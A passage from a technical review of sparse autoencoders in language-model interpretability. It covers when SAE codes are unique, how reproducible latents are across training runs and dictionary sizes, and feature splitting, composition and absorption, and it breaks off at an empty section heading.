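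Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE exactly recovers the true features if they are so sparse that almost no input contains more than one, and that this solution is unique if the dictionary is the right size. When features are less sparse, those that share dimensions shrink or vanish, as green did. The proofs are for an SAE that has no biases and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, with features that occur independently. Real SAEs are more flexible, so the theorems don't rule out recovery in practice. But they guarantee it only for extremely sparse features, and an SAE with 40 active latents per token is far from that case.

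Latents can also switch because of the cutoff that decides which ones fire. If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 2, a score of 2.01 produces an entry of 2.01 in the code, but a score of 1.99 produces zero. In a TopK SAE with 40 active latents, the 40th and 41st can trade places after an equally small change. Any list of what is present needs a cutoff, so even a perfect dictionary would have some borderline latents. This fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that latents that barely make the top k are the most likely to stop firing, but the cutoff can't explain why a strong latent would stop.

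A better encoder is the obvious remedy, and theoretical estimates suggest that some improvement is possible. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a suitable nonlinear method, compared with about 20,000 with a linear one. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions. The estimates are rough because they set the unknown constants in both formulas to 1.

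However, their experiments suggest that the encoder is not the main problem. They trained SAEs on synthetic data in which some pairs of concepts never occurred together, and the SAEs did badly when tested on those pairs. Replacing the encoder with an iterative solver, which works out each code from scratch, didn't fix this when the solver used the SAE's dictionary. With the true dictionary, the same solver recovered the concepts almost perfectly. The SAE had learned directions that were substantially wrong, and no encoder can make up for that. This is relevant to adversarial edits because a headline containing "UITableView" is also a combination that training data would rarely include.

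### Two directions ten degrees apart

Codes can also be unstable when directions in the dictionary are too similar. Suppose two latents have directions of length 1 that are 10° apart, and only one latent can fire. An activation of length 1 lies between them, 4.9° from the first and 5.1° from the second. Its scores are 0.9963 and 0.9960, so the first latent fires. If the activation turns 0.2° towards the second direction, the second latent fires instead. This moves the activation by 0.35% of its length but completely changes the set of active latents. The reconstruction error is 8.5% of the activation's length both before and after.

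Switching between perpendicular directions takes a much larger change. An activation that lies exactly on one of them has to move by at least 71% of its length before the other fits better, or 77% if its length has to stay the same, compared with 8.7% for the pair 10° apart. An activation halfway between perpendicular directions would still switch easily, but with one latent allowed, its error would be about 71% of its length, so training would strongly favor adding a better direction. Between the close pair, the error is small everywhere, so the loss barely reflects how unstable the choice of latent is.

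The switch may also matter less than it appears to. The two reconstructions point in nearly the same direction, so a later layer would probably treat them alike, even though their lists of active latents don't overlap at all.

Coherence, written μ, measures how close the closest pair is. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary, so a value of 0 means that they are all perpendicular. A classical theorem says that if an activation has an exact code with k active latents, no other code with k or fewer can rebuild it, provided that

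k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

If two different such codes rebuilt the same activation, their difference would consist of at most 2k weighted directions that sum to zero. The other directions, at most 2k − 1 of them, would have to cancel the one with the largest weight. Each can contribute at most μ times that weight, so cancellation requires (2k − 1)μ ≥ 1, which the condition excludes.

With μ = 0.1, the bound is 5.5, so exact codes with up to five active latents are unique. For the pair 10° apart, μ = 0.985 and the bound is 1.008, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single active latent. (The example above doesn't contradict the guarantee, because neither latent rebuilt the activation exactly.) One close pair can set μ for a dictionary of any size.

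Removing the close pairs wouldn't make the guarantee apply to realistic SAEs. By the Welch bound, any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.0325, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active latents. SAEs of that size often use 40. Their codes may still be unambiguous, but coherence is too blunt a measure to show it.

The restricted isometry property is less blunt, because it considers combinations of directions and not just the worst pair. A dictionary D has the property at order s if, for every code z with at most s active latents,

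(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The property means that adding up a few directions gives a vector of about the length it would have if they were perpendicular. The difference between two codes with k active latents each has at most 2k nonzero entries, so if the property holds at order 2k with δ below 1, two different codes can't give the same activation. A smaller δ also protects against noise. For the pair of directions 10° apart, adding one and subtracting the other would give a squared length of 2 if they were perpendicular, but it gives 0.03, so δ is at least 0.985.

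Nobody can check this property directly for a large dictionary. With 4,096 latents and k = 40, there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ combinations of 80. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore require it only for combinations that actually arise, namely the latents that fire on either of two inputs drawn from the data. They estimate how well a dictionary meets this weaker condition by taking the 80 latents with the largest scores on an input and computing

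R = (sum of squared cosines between different latents) / 80

where the sum counts each pair twice. Perpendicular latents would give R = 0, and random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.10. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, a small language model, Nelson and colleagues measured 0.183. A single pair 10° apart adds about 0.024. If the other latents overlap no more than random directions would, there is room for only about three such pairs among the 3,160 that 80 latents form.

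That is a rough calculation from an average, for a small dictionary. Groups of latents can also nearly cancel without any two being nearly parallel, and dictionaries with a hundred thousand entries may be more crowded. Still, the calculation suggests that near-duplicates are not the usual reason latents switch, at least in an SAE like this one.

### One dictionary, several codes

Researchers often check whether an SAE is reproducible by comparing the directions that two training runs learned. Nelson and colleagues prove that this check can miss differences between encoders. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that rebuilds every activation equally well but uses different latents on some of them.

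The proof relies on two pairs of latents that lie in the same plane. One pair lies along the axes, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other is at roughly (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first pair, and also about 0.75 times the sum of the second. Both codes reconstruct the point without error using two active latents, but they share no latents. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. It doesn't show that trained dictionaries behave this way, because the dictionary in the proof is deliberately degenerate.

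Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if both satisfy the weaker isometry condition and have low reconstruction error, and if the latents fire in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. While checking the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, they found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

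The requirement for varied combinations may be hard to meet with real features. It implies that for any two latents, there must be two inputs, one activating each latent, that share no active latents. This is impossible if a "dog" latent fires on every input that activates a "spaniel" latent, since both inputs would then activate "dog". The guarantee is also weak unless the error is small, and on Pythia-160M the error was 0.166 for a TopK SAE, measured as squared distance on activations scaled to length 1.

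To get closer to these conditions, Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design in three steps. They first allowed negative entries in the code, so one latent can cover two opposite directions. They then added a penalty based on R, and finally replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code five times. They trained each design repeatedly from different random starts, matched the latents across runs and measured how well the codes agreed. The table gives the number of latents that fired in both runs divided by the number that fired in either. The real activations come from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model.

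| Design | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative entries | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With isometry penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

With 40 active latents, a value of 0.40 means two runs share about 23 of them, and 0.63 means about 31. On the language model, allowing negative entries produced all of the improvement, and the isometry penalty undid some of it. On the image model, the penalty helped a little.

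On synthetic data built from a true dictionary, the five-step encoder (last row) made separate runs agree almost perfectly. On real activations, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs, but its runs agreed least about which latents fire. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is that training doesn't find the best solution. It is also possible that real activations don't come from a single sparse dictionary, in which case a more powerful encoder would have more ways to fit them well.

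They also kept the dictionaries that the SAEs had learned but computed the codes with an iterative solver instead of the one-step encoder. On both real models, and for all four designs, the solver's codes overlapped less between runs than the SAE's own. These results compare training runs, so they don't show how either method would respond to an edited input. But they make it less likely that replacing the encoder with more exact inference would by itself stabilise the latents.

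### A plane with no preferred axes

Some disagreement between runs would remain even with perfect optimisation. Suppose a model uses a plane to represent something, and activations are spread evenly in every direction around its centre. An SAE with four latents for this plane, pointing in the positive and negative directions along two perpendicular axes, can rebuild every point exactly if two latents can fire at once. For example, it rebuilds the point (3, 4) as 3 along one axis and 4 along the other.

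If we turn the axes by 30°, the same point is about 4.60 along one new axis and 1.96 along the other, and the SAE still rebuilds it exactly with two latents. The same is true for every point and every angle. A penalty on the total size of the code doesn't favor any angle either, because its average is the same at every angle when the data are evenly spread. The random start may therefore determine which axes the SAE learns, and every latent in the plane could differ between two runs without either run being wrong.

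This ambiguity differs from the one in the 10° example. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish between recovering the code when the dictionary is known and recovering the dictionary itself. Here, each point in the plane has only one code once the axes are chosen, but nothing determines which axes to choose. If negative entries are allowed, two perpendicular latents can replace four, and they satisfy the isometry property perfectly at any angle, so better isometry wouldn't help. The guarantee from Nelson and colleagues doesn't apply because it requires latents to fire in varied combinations, and these two almost always fire together.

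Uneven data can determine the angle, depending on the loss. If every activation lay on one of two perpendicular lines, a penalty on the total size of the code would favour axes along those lines, since turning them by 45° would make each code 41% larger. A TopK SAE that allows two active latents would have the same loss at any angle, because it would rebuild the points exactly and using only one latent wouldn't lower its loss. If it allowed only one active latent, the loss would be lowest with the axes along the lines. The data in this example have a natural set of axes, but whether the SAE finds them depends on a setting the researcher chose.

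## Retraining the dictionary: which latents come back

If the random initial weights can decide which axes an SAE learns for one plane, they might decide much of the dictionary. Researchers can test this directly by retraining the SAE on the same activations, changing only those weights, and checking which latents come back. The published share of latents that come back ranges from about 1% to more than 80%, partly because the SAEs really differ and partly because researchers differ in what they count as the same latent.

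### Matching latents between two runs

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run has no special connection with latent 500 in another. Researchers therefore have to pair up the latents before they can compare two runs. They usually measure similarity by the cosine between decoder directions and use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing π with the highest average:

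mean matched cosine = (1/F) · max over π of Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))

Here F is the number of latents in each dictionary, and d and d′ are the decoder directions of the two runs. A method that takes less compute matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents have the same match.

Many studies count a latent as having come back if its cosine with its partner is at least 0.7. This is far above chance. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 other random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14. But matched latents can still be far from identical, since a cosine of 0.7 allows their directions to be 46° apart.

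Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the cosine similarities between matched latents form two clusters, one high and one low, so a cutoff between them is reasonable. They also got almost the same count whichever pairing method they used.

Requiring the encoders to match too can make a much bigger difference to how many latents come back. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of latents had a decoder partner with cosine similarity above 0.7 in another run. Only 1.7% passed a stricter test, which required a latent to have the same partner by encoder and by decoder, with both cosines above 0.7. Two runs can learn the same direction without using it on the same inputs, as Nelson and colleagues'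 theorem also implies.

### From 30% to more than 80%

Paulo and Belrose used the strict test. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, giving each run the same text in the same order, and found that two runs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding more runs increased the matches only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training.

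Some of the unmatched latents looked interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted its firing with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer, often non-English, words. A single run therefore probably misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

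Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not an exhaustive, universal list of the features a model uses. They have strong evidence that the list is not exhaustive, because each dictionary contains plausible latents that the other lacks. This evidence is less informative about the latents that appear in both, which could still correspond to features of the model.

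According to Google DeepMind, every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so agreement between those SAEs is weaker evidence of shared structure in the model than it might appear.

*Position* argues that much higher consistency is attainable. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents reached a mean matched cosine of 0.82, and on Gemma 2 2B they reached 0.79. These means measure how similar the matched latents were on average, not the share of latents that came back. On Pythia, 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Pairs with similar directions also tended to receive similar descriptions.

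These figures come from favourable conditions. For each design, the researchers tried several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest consistency. On Pythia, this was 20 active latents per token, the fewest they tried. The dictionaries were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's and were trained on a different part of the model, and their latents had to match only in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that smaller, sparser dictionaries should agree more, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

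The two papers do conflict over which design is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at the same sparsity. In *Position*, ReLU SAEs came last on both models, with mean cosines of 0.47 and 0.57. This may be partly because the ReLU SAEs on Pythia had many latents that almost never fired. Rare latents match badly, and the mean weights all latents equally. Even among TopK latents, the mean cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent.

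*Position* also uses a test on synthetic data to show why disagreement between runs need not mean that an SAE has failed. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, the true features had a mean cosine of 0.95 with their best-matching latents, but two runs had a mean cosine of only 0.77 with each other. The spare latents can learn different directions in each run without preventing the SAE from finding the true features. Part of the gap arises because the comparison with the true features covers only 80 latents, while the comparison between runs covers all 160.

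### Ninety-six runs of one SAE

A comparison of two runs can't show whether the same latents come back every time. If 75% of latents find a match, each latent might have a 75% chance of recurring, or three quarters might always recur and the rest never. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, distinguished these possibilities by training 96 TopK SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. For every latent in one run, they calculated

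p̂ = (number of other runs that contain a match) / 95

where a match is any decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7.

On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About half had a match in at least 95% of them, and roughly a tenth had one in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these two groups stable and unstable. "Recurring" and "one-off" are clearer names, since the test involves retraining the SAE, not editing its input. The remaining 40% or so of latents fit neither label and had a match in roughly 60% of the other runs on average.

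One-off latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for recurring ones. At these rates, at least half of the 64 latents active on a typical token are recurring, and only about three are one-off. One-off latents therefore make up a much smaller share of the latents active on a typical token than of the dictionary.

The two groups also respond to different things. Typical one-off latents fire on words that start with "Tro" or contain "cran", while typical recurring latents fire on reflexive pronouns or on "no longer" and similar negations. Automatically generated descriptions contained the word "substring" for 39% of one-off latents and 11% of recurring ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of one-off latents and 32% of recurring ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted a balanced set of 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

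Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of recurring and one-off latents, then measured how much worse the SAE rebuilt the activation and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token from the rebuilt activation. They removed four one-off latents for every recurring one, which more than makes up for the difference in firing rate, but removing recurring latents still did far more damage on both measures.

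This is good evidence that the latents that come back carry most of the useful signal. It is less clear that one-off latents are unimportant relative to how strongly they fire, because recurring latents fire more strongly and the comparison didn't adjust for that. The result also suggests that one-off latents vary because the training loss barely constrains latents that contribute little to reconstruction, so the random initialization has more influence on them.

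Repeating the experiment with other SAE designs on the same layer of GPT-2 showed a tradeoff between recurrence and reconstruction. The table gives some of the results.

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Recurring | One-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
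| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs were the most reproducible, as Paulo and Belrose had found, but they explained the least variance. JumpReLU SAEs had fewer one-off latents than TopK SAEs at the same reconstruction level.

More training reduced the share of one-off latents until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The share also depended heavily on the model and layer. In GPT-2 it fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10, and at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B it was only 0.5%. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M it reached 47% for a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, but at layer 4 of GPT-2, larger dictionaries had fewer one-off latents. So Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less does not always hold.

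### One-off latents in a shared region

A latent might not come back because the new run doesn't capture that part of the activation, or because it represents the same part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They took the one-off latents from one run, found the main directions they span, and checked how well those directions accounted for another run's one-off latents. The directions did almost as well as the other run's own main directions.

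A simple classifier trained to pick out one-off latents from their decoder directions in one run worked nearly as well in other runs. One-off latents therefore tend to occupy the same region of activation space in each run, even though their individual directions change.

The region is large, though. Gerasimov and colleagues measured its size by effective rank, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to those the latents barely use. The one-off latents had an effective rank of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. For recurring latents, it was about 80%. A region that covers more than half of the space constrains latents much less than a plane in which two runs choose different axes.

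An experiment on synthetic data showed that a shared region can produce one-off latents. The data was built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. For the 20 in the plane, the chance of a latent recurring was only about 0.25, and the latents matched the true features poorly, although they covered a similar region across runs.

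This example contains 20 definite features that the SAEs don't find, unlike the evenly filled plane, whose axes can turn freely. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the features by taking examples with exactly one active one-off latent, adding that latent's direction back to the reconstruction error, and clustering the results. The procedure isn't a practical remedy because it requires knowing how many features to look for, but the recovery shows that latents can vary between runs even when the activations contain definite features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show how many of GPT-2's one-off latents arise this way.

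### What makes two latents the same

So far, a match has mostly meant a similar decoder direction. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare this with two alternatives. Activation similarity measures whether two latents fire on the same inputs and with similar relative strength:

ρ = E[z_j z′_k] / √(E[z_j²] · E[z′_k²])

where z_j and z′_k are the latents' entries in the two codes and E is an average over inputs. Causal similarity measures whether removing each latent's contribution changes the model's output in the same way on the same inputs.

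Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even if both SAEs rebuild every activation exactly. Two latents can add the same direction but never fire together, or always fire together but add perpendicular directions. If the rest of the model were linear, with matrix J, causal similarity would combine the two kinds of information:

causal similarity = ρ · cos(J d_j, J d′_k)

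Latents that never fire together would then have zero causal similarity, however close their directions were. Perpendicular latents that always fire together could have a causal similarity of 1 if the later layers turned both directions into the same change in output. Real models aren't linear, so this holds only approximately, and only for small changes.

The share of latents that come back depends heavily on the similarity measure. In five small SAEs trained on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for children's stories, only 1.1% of latents had a partner in another run with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. With the same cutoff for activation similarity, the figure was 29% on stories about families and 31% on stories about animals.

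But a cutoff of 0.7 is easier to meet for activations. These SAEs had 64 latents with 16 active at a time, so two unrelated latents that each fired at constant strength on a random quarter of tokens would already score 0.25. A latent that fires on half the tokens where another does, and nowhere else, scores 0.71 if their strengths are constant and equal, so it would count as a match.

A yes-or-no match also hides partial overlap. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore weight each latent by its share of its dictionary's total squared activation. They then look for the way to move the weights of one dictionary onto those of another with the smallest total penalty, where moving weight between two latents adds a penalty of 2(1 − ρ) per unit of weight. A small extra term spreads the weight out and makes the solution unique.

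In one pair of runs, a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" sent 99% of its weight to a latent with the same top words, but that weight made up only 55% of the second latent's total. The first latent is almost entirely contained in the second, but not the reverse, so they are only partly the same feature.

The method was applied to TinyStories-1M, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, using SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents for the three larger models. The strongest latents held about half of the total weight but accounted for only 16–29% of the disagreement between runs, while the weakest held about a tenth and accounted for 28–40%. This agrees with the evidence from decoder directions that minor latents differ most between runs.

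The strongest group contained only 2 to 16 latents, often for punctuation and common function words, so we can infer little about more interesting concepts from their good agreement. The comparison is also imprecise for Pythia. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared a Pythia SAE with itself, the method left only 28–29% of the weight on the original latents.

Agreement between runs can also depend on the text. On TinyStories-1M, runs disagreed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals. None of the larger models, with ten runs each, showed a clear difference between the two topics. The experiments measured agreement only by activation similarity, so they don't show whether different runs find latents with the same effects on the model.

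Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, examined small neural networks trained to solve six differential equations, such as the one for heat flow. They trained three networks per equation and three SAEs per network, each with 512 latents. Few latents came back, with only 1–2% having a matched cosine above 0.7. The mean was 0.33–0.37, compared with roughly 0.25 for random directions in the same 128-dimensional space.

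Patil and colleagues argue that the latents' causal effects were nevertheless stable. They removed the latents that best tracked known physical quantities and measured what fraction of the solution's domain contained 80% of the resulting change. They report a standard deviation below 0.05 in this fraction for four of the six equations, but their results table gives standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.33, around means of 0.17 to 0.48.

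Some of that spread may come from averaging over different physical quantities. A more basic problem is that the study compares separately trained physics networks rather than SAEs trained on the same network. The measure also captures how concentrated an effect is but not where it occurs, so two latents that affect opposite ends of the domain could get the same score. The study therefore doesn't establish that different SAE runs find the same causal effects under different latents.

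### Making runs agree

Jedryszek and Crook tried adding a penalty on large weights to the SAE's loss. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active latents per token, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents live, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

The surviving latents also seemed better for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to push the model's output towards a concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE, because the automated pipeline couldn't produce a valid description of them. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 8%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't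 train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most recurrent latents (those with the highest p̂), and trained the new dictionary briefly on about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its average interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85. It did slightly worse on two tests of how precisely researchers can remove a concept by switching off latents. A dictionary built from the least recurrent latents reconstructed activations worse than an SAE trained from scratch for the same short time.

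A pooled dictionary can consist mostly of recurring latents without losing much accuracy. Pooling doesn't make a single training run more reliable, because it still requires training several SAEs and filtering the results. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the pooled dictionary further, some of its latents drifted towards directions that recur less often. This suggests that such directions help with reconstruction, and that filtering them out may remove something real.

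### Errors that every run repeats

Retraining can't expose an error that occurs in every run. For example, if "blue" and "square" nearly always occur together in the training text, every run could reduce the number of active latents by learning one for "blue square" instead of one for each word. That latent would come back in every run even if the model represented the two properties separately. Retraining also can't expose the preference for cue words over diffuse reasoning that Ma and colleagues derived from the sparsity penalty, since every run shares that penalty.

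SAEs whose latents agree more across training runs can describe the activations less accurately. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, ReLU SAEs had the most recurring latents but explained the least variance. *Position* likewise warns that an SAE with too few active latents may learn features that are consistent across runs but incomplete.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues used the same procedure to train SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the recurring latents disappeared, and one-off latents became dominant. The SAE procedure alone therefore doesn't explain the recurring latents in the real GPT-2, which must depend on something the model learned. Automated descriptions of the random model's latents could still score highly, so recurrence is a useful extra check on latents that look interpretable.

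The control can't show that the recurring latents divide up what the model learned the same way the model does. All 96 runs used the same text in the same order, the same loss, the same number of active latents and the same dictionary size, and any of these could favour the same wrong division every time. A stronger test would vary these as well as the random seed.

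## Changing the size of the dictionary: splitting, composition and absorption

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for it in a small SAE. In a larger SAE for the same model, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for stretches of it that encode ordinary characters.

This fits their conjecture that small dictionaries summarise a longer list of true features, but two findings count against it. Larger dictionaries also merge separate properties into one latent, and their general latents stop firing on some cases their labels cover.

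### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents between them, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one contribution per latent, so they could add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one without retraining either. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

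Trying every combination would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents into two groups. They called a latent "novel" if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. They called the rest "reconstruction latents" and used them to replace their closest counterparts in the smaller SAE.

One novel latent in the SAE with 1,536 entries fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the 768-entry SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Both SAEs have a higher squared error on inputs where this latent fires than on other inputs, by 0.59 for the smaller SAE and 0.29 for the larger one.

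Of the 1,536 latents, 657 were novel, and adding all of them to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so missing information seems to explain about half of the difference. This is a rough estimate, because adding latents also increases the number active at once, which would make reconstruction easier anyway.

Seed-dependence explains little of this. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 cutoff, against 57% when they compared the 1,536-entry SAE with the smaller one. The cutoff is less secure, because it divides a continuous range of similarities in two, as Shi and colleagues point out, and Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for a pair of Gemma Scope SAEs. Still, in that pair too, adding dissimilar latents tended to help and adding similar ones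 tended to hurt.

The stitching results are therefore evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. They don't show whether some larger dictionary would be complete, although the error was still falling at 98,304 latents.

### Larger dictionaries can be less atomic

Some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the larger SAE combining properties that the smaller one represented separately. If larger dictionaries only split broad latents into narrower ones, each narrow latent should have one broad counterpart.

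Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as separate features. An SAE with six latents can have one for each feature, so a blue square activates two latents. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. If the "blue" and "square" directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1, the two separate latents add 2 to a penalty on the sum of latent activations, while the combined latent adds √2, or about 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the training loss favours the nine combinations, even though the model has only six features. The smaller SAE avoids this mistake only because it has too few latents to cover every combination.

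To look for such combinations in a real SAE, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first, using each direction as one training example. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, or meta-latents, and rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE from about four of them, explaining 55% of the directions' variance.

The decompositions often make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby has meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Some meta-latents are odder, such as the one for Californian cities in the latent for the Android operating system.

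Leask and colleagues tested whether a latent can be identified from its meta-latents. They gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The other candidates were random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough. The descriptions also leaked some information about the answer, because each meta-latent's description drew on descriptions of the latents that use it, including the correct one. This leakage was probably small, since a meta-latent contributes to about 85 latents on average.

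The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with their closest matches from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the decompositions became only slightly less accurate. This is good evidence that many latents in a large dictionary are approximately mixtures of latents from a small one, which counts against their being atomic.

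The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence about the model's own units. Shi and colleagues note that the meta-SAE uses only decoder weights, and that nobody tested the decompositions on activations or with interventions. A model could represent Einstein as a single unit that isn't built from the units for scientists and Germans, even if its direction lies close to theirs. The meta-SAE also left 45% of the variance unexplained, so "Einstein" may well have a component of its own.

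Together, the two experiments also challenge uniqueness, since no dictionary size stands out as the right one. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They don't know whether canonical units exist, and their methods don't find such units or determine which size to use. They advise trying several sizes for each task. When they used a single latent to predict properties such as the sentiment of a review, the best size depended on the dataset.

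### A latent for S that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied absorption using the task of identifying a word's first letter, where the correct answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the best-matching latent in each of the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

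No SAE matched the probes. In the sparsest SAEs, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and in the least sparse SAEs it was the other way round.

Some letters had split into several latents. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, which Chanin and colleagues consider harmless because the two are easy to find and combine. Other latents had less predictable gaps. A latent at layer 3 fires on most words beginning with S, but on "short" a latent for that word fires instead, although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word.

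The "short" latent carries the missing information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds roughly as much of the S direction as the S latent would have.

The model relies on this contribution. Chanin and colleagues measured the model's score for the letter S minus its average score for the other letters. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When they removed the S direction from the latent's contribution and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

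To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for that letter fired. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35. Rates were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption also appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on two other models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

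These rates could be too low or too high. The measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed letter, or where the main latent still fires weakly, and Chanin and colleagues think it probably underestimates absorption. Shi and colleagues object that the measure depends on three hand-set thresholds, with no estimate of how often it counts a false case. It also covers only one task and stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token.

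When a latent is used as a monitor, which words it misses may matter more than how often it misses. A monitor based on the S latent would work on most S words but fail on "short" every time, and an average over many words would hide this. Absorption can also cause latent fragility without any loss of reconstruction accuracy.

### How absorption lowers the loss

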